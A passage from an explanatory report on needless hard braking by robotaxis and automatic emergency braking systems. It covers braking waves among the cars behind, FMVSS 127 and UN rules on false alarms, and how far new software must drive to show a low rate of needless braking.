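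In Google's study, nearly all the crashes happened before the braking, which took place in September 2025, so that braking can't have caused them. Changing a road can also change how people brake on it. At a junction in Indiana, hard braking fell by 14% after engineers let cars turn left only when oncoming traffic had a red light. Arora and Li state that their results don't show how risky a driver's behaviour is apart from location.

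The link between hard braking and crashes may not hold at all for a learned planner. Li and colleagues treat hard braking as an evasive manoeuvre, and so as a sign that something dangerous happened. But when a planner brakes for a shadow, there is no danger until it brakes. A low rate of hard braking doesn't prove that a planner is safe either, because one that fails to brake for pedestrians would also have a low rate.

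An operator could measure the effect of braking directly by randomly assigning two versions of its software to cars in the same city during the same weeks, and counting how often the cars are struck from behind. But at Waymo's rate of 0.26 reportable strikes per million miles, each version would have to drive about 300 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The test would be shorter if it also counted minor bumps, or hard braking with another vehicle close behind, which is far more common than crashes and more closely related to the danger than hard braking in general.

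### The fourth car back

A braking car can also cause problems for cars well behind it. In *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025) simulated emergency stops on a motorway. Each driver in their model can see only the car directly ahead, so the reaction delays add up. With an assumed reaction time of 2.5 seconds for unassisted drivers, the first follower starts to brake 2.5 seconds after the lead car, the second after 5 seconds and the third after 7.5 seconds.

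Whether the braking grows or fades along the line depends on the gaps. Suppose all the cars are travelling at speed *v* with a gap *g* between them, each driver takes a time *τ* to react to the car ahead, and each then brakes just hard enough to stop without touching it. If the car ahead stops within a distance *D*, the follower has

*D* + *g* − *vτ*

in which to stop. If the gap is longer than the distance covered while reacting, each driver has more room than the one in front and can brake more gently. If it is shorter, each has less room and must brake harder.

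If a robotaxi brakes to a stop from 15 m/s at 4 m/s², and the human drivers in a line behind it each take 1.5 seconds to react, each travels 22.5 m before reacting.

| Car | Braking needed with 18 m gaps | Braking needed with 27 m gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 4.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| First follower | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Second follower | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Third follower | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Fourth follower | 11.1 | 2.4 |

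With the shorter gaps, the fourth follower can't stop in time even on dry asphalt. If the robotaxi had braked at 2 m/s² instead, the fourth follower would have needed to brake at only 2.9 m/s². Real drivers often do better than these followers because they can see brake lights through the windows of the car ahead, and many start slowing before they have to.

A robotaxi can also reduce hard braking behind it when another car brakes first. If the second follower in the 18 m line were a robotaxi that reacted within half a second, it would need to brake at only 3.3 m/s² instead of 5.9 m/s², and everyone behind it would have more room. Whether a fleet makes traffic smoother overall therefore depends on how often its cars start a wave of braking and how often they dampen one. Measuring this on the road would require data on the movements of several cars in a row, which crash reports don't contain.

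A braking car could also warn the whole line by radio, so the fourth driver could react as soon as the first. But both cars need the equipment, and if a fifth of all cars have it, only one pair in 25 can communicate. In Lucas-Estañ and colleagues' simulations, radio warnings prevented more collisions than on-board sensors only when more than a fifth of cars had the radio equipment.

If the fourth follower hits the third, the crash won't appear in Waymo's comparison, which includes only crashes in which another road user or object touched the Waymo car. The human benchmark has the same gap, since police records don't list a driver who braked three cars ahead and drove on.

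## What rules and release tests demand of braking

Regulators, like developers, have to trade off missed braking against needless braking. A rule that is strict about collisions but lenient about needless braking pushes manufacturers to build cars that brake too readily.

### The US emergency braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles, with no exception for driverless ones. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), sets out track tests that a car passes only if it doesn't touch the target.

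| Target | Test speed without driver braking |
|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10 to 80 km/h |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h |
| Car 12 to 40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road, by day or night | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the road, by day or night | 10 to 55 km/h |
| Adult walking along the road, by day or night | 10 to 65 km/h |

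For the stationary and slower cars, further tests at up to 100 km/h add moderate braking by the driver.

The child test can require very hard braking. A child mannequin walks out from behind the parked cars at 5 km/h, about 2.2 m from the middle of the test car's path, and reaches the middle 1.6 seconds later. A car travelling at 50 km/h is 22 m away when the child appears, so it must brake at 4.4 m/s² to stop in time, or at 6.4 m/s² if detection and brake response take half a second. The child in the test always keeps walking, but many children on real streets stop at the kerb, and braking for them is unnecessary.

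### Two tests for needless braking

FMVSS 127 tests for false alarms in two scenes, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²) to whatever braking the driver applies.

A car can therefore pass while braking harder than the 2.02 m/s² above which de Winkel and colleagues' participants called a push "terrible". The standard also limits peak deceleration but not how long the braking lasts. At a steady 2.4 m/s², a car stops from 80 km/h in 103 m. The test begins 111 m from the plate, so in theory a car could come to a complete stop before the harmless steel plate and still meet the limit.

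Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, asked for a limit of zero because braking at 0.25 g would be noticeable to passengers and could confuse the driver. NHTSA replied that weak braking is hard to distinguish from the effects of wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash. Passenger comfort was not among its reasons for the limit.

Neither scene includes a pedestrian, so a car that braked hard for everyone standing near the kerb could pass every test in the standard. NHTSA concedes that the two tests are "by no means comprehensive". It relies on manufacturers to prevent other false alarms, and can treat excessive ones as a safety defect, which may lead to a recall.

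NHTSA also considered requiring cars to record every time automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Bosch, which makes such systems, objected that a recorder can't show whether the decision to brake was reasonable given the sensor data. Volkswagen said that judging this would usually require camera footage, which most current cars can't store. The agency dropped the idea. The recordings would at least have shown how often cars brake hard on their own, which a track test can't show.

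### The carmakers' objections

Carmakers and suppliers argued that a ban on any contact would make cars brake from far away, before a collision was imminent. Honda gave the example of a road that curves to the left with a car parked on the right. The parked car is straight ahead until the road bends, so a system that has to brake early may brake for it.

For pedestrians, the carmakers' trade group proposed banning contact only at speeds up to 30 km/h. Above that, a car could hit the test mannequin at up to 25 km/h. At 60 km/h, with braking at 8 m/s², this would let the car start braking only 3 m, or 0.18 seconds, later. A lidar that scans ten times a second would get roughly two more scans in that time, which might be enough to reject some false detections. NHTSA refused, saying that hitting a person isn't acceptable at any speed.

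The agency also rejected the pass mark used in its consumer ratings programme, which is five successful runs out of seven. A system that avoids contact in 95% of runs would meet that mark 99.6% of the time, but would complete seven runs without a failure only 70% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seven clean runs, it would need to succeed in 99.3% of them. Braking earlier is an easy way to gain that margin, so the carmakers' concern is plausible.

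NHTSA answered that well-designed systems would not brake falsely and that existing cars were close to passing. One of the six 2023 models it tested avoided contact at least once in every test with a vehicle ahead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that 33 of 194 systems avoided the pedestrian mannequin in every daytime test, and 12 of 114 did so in every nighttime test. These results show that a car can pass, but they don't measure how often the same car brakes needlessly on the road, which was the carmakers' concern.

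In November 2024, NHTSA made small corrections to the standard and denied the other requests in petitions against it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the trade group, then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that the lawsuit and a freeze on regulation had left carmakers unsure when and in what form the rule would take effect.

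Manufacturers must comply from 1 September 2029, and small ones have an extra year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years. The 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change is already final. NHTSA's administrator said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", and preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light. The agency is now asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

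### Lane keeping and cruise control

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane and the person in the driver's seat takes over when asked. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, a category meant for imminent collisions. Needless braking at 4 m/s² is below that threshold, though passengers would find it very unpleasant.

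Guidance annexed to the regulation helps decide which collisions are preventable by describing a competent, careful human driver who reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) of braking within 0.6 seconds. That implies a jerk of nearly 13 m/s³, more than four times the loosest comfort limit from passenger research. In May 2026, the UK proposed an amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), that would also require the system to be free of unreasonable risk to the car's occupants and other road users.

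UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars with human drivers. According to NHTSA, it allows some contact at low speed, and its false-alarm tests include curves and turns as well as a drive between parked cars. It is therefore more lenient than the US standard about collisions, but it tests for needless braking in more situations, including the kind of bend that worried Honda. NHTSA agreed that curves and turns were relevant but didn't add them to the US tests.

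The standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, limits how hard the system may brake whether or not the braking is necessary. In the 2018 edition, the limits depend on speed:

| Speed | Deceleration, averaged over 2 s | Jerk while braking, averaged over 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 m/s | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s³ |
| Above 20 m/s | 3.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s³ |

Between these speeds, the limits change gradually. Averaging makes them looser than they look, because even an abrupt jump from no braking to 2 m/s² stays within the jerk limit at any speed. The limits work because a driver is there to brake harder in an emergency. A driverless car would need an exception for emergencies, and its software would have to determine when one had begun.

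### The new UN rules for driverless cars

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a draft UN Regulation, No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so the outcome should be known at the end of January 2027. In the United States, NHTSA used its *Notice and Request for Comment* to ask for views on the global text and how it might relate to future domestic rules.

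Both texts depend less on pass-or-fail tests than FMVSS 127 does. They rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains that the evidence for the global regulation must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. This approach can cover far more situations than FMVSS 127's tests with a steel plate and two parked cars, but the result depends on what the manufacturer chooses to measure and how hard the authority questions it.

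Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft Regulation, on unreasonable disruption to traffic, comes closest to limiting needless braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) lists a British proposal to clarify that the paragraph permits normal interaction, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn, even though it makes other drivers adjust their speed. A car that repeatedly braked for no reason would presumably breach the paragraph, but an approval authority would have to judge how frequent the braking must be to count as unreasonable.

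| Text | Collisions | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | No contact in any test | Less than 0.25 g of added braking in two scenes |
| UN Regulation 157 | None that are foreseeable and preventable | Braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency |
| UN Regulation 152 | Some low-speed contact allowed | Several false-alarm scenes |
| ISO 15622 | Left to the driver | Limits on all braking and jerk |
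| New UN rules | No unreasonable risk | No unreasonable disruption to traffic |

The rules are therefore stricter about collisions than about needless braking. None of them seems to cap how often a car may brake needlessly per kilometre, or to set a numerical comfort limit for a driverless vehicle. A manufacturer can't certify a car that fails a collision test, but one that often brakes for shadows may go unchallenged until complaints or crashes accumulate.

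### What operators check before a release

Operators must fill this gap with their own release criteria, but they publish few numbers. Waymo's 2025 paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* treats approval of new software as an assessment of the risk that would remain after release. Waymo's automated Critic also checks comfort. No robotaxi company seems to have published the rate of needless braking at which it would hold back a release.

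Simulation is the cheapest check, but a clean result doesn't rule out rare needless braking. Li Auto's comfort test contains 6,000 harmless scenes. If a new version braked in none of them, its true rate of needless braking could still be as high as 0.05% per scene. A car that met one such scene every kilometre might brake needlessly as often as once every 2,000 km.

Rider feedback reveals frequent, mild faults well, such as a car that taps its brakes at every junction, but it is poor at revealing rare ones. If a car brakes hard for no reason once every 100,000 km and the average trip is 8 km, riders will feel it on only about one trip in 12,500.

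In a staged rollout, the operator releases new software to a few cars and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Li Auto ran its learned brake in shadow mode before letting it act, and Zoox corrected its braking faults in test vehicles four months before it updated its driverless robotaxis. Early stages are likely to catch only frequent faults. The first 3,000 km have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once every 1,000 km on average, but only a 3% chance of exposing one that occurs once every 100,000 km.

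### How far a version must drive

Suppose needless hard braking occurs at random at an average rate of *r* per kilometre. The probability of seeing none in *N* kilometres is

e^(−*rN*)

If a car brakes hard needlessly at an average rate of *r* times per kilometre, the probability that it drives *N* kilometres without doing so falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate after *N* kilometres without an event is therefore about 3/*N*. To show that the rate is below one per 100,000 km, the car must drive 300,000 km without an event. One event raises the required distance to about 474,000 km, and two raise it to 630,000 km.

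A large operator can easily run this test, since a hundred cars that each drive 300 km a day cover 300,000 km in ten days. Passing it is harder. Software that brakes needlessly once every 300,000 km on average is three times better than the target, but has only a 37% chance of completing the distance without doing so. To have a 90% chance, it would have to brake needlessly only about once every 2.8 million km.

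Reviewers also have to decide which hard brakings were needless. At the rates Google measured for people on local and arterial roads, 300,000 km would include roughly 3,700 to 5,600 hard brakings, nearly all of them presumably justified. If reviewers recognise only half of the needless ones, the required distance doubles. The formula also assumes that events are independent and that the test roads resemble those the car will drive on. If the shadow of one bridge triggers the brakes every time, the result depends mostly on how often the test route passes under that bridge.

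Waiting for crashes would take far longer. Cruise's crude ratio for all hard braking is one crash per 763 events. If the same ratio held for needless hard braking, a car that met the target would have one such crash every 76 million km. Showing that the crash rate was no higher than that would take about 229 million km without such a crash, more than half the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

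Retraining a learned planner can change its response to any scene, so an operator can't assume that kilometres driven by the old version count towards testing the new one. Replaying old recordings through the new version reduces the driving needed. But once engineers have used those recordings to remove false alarms, a replay without false alarms shows only that they fixed the cases they knew about. They need fresh recordings to estimate how often the new version will brake needlessly elsewhere.
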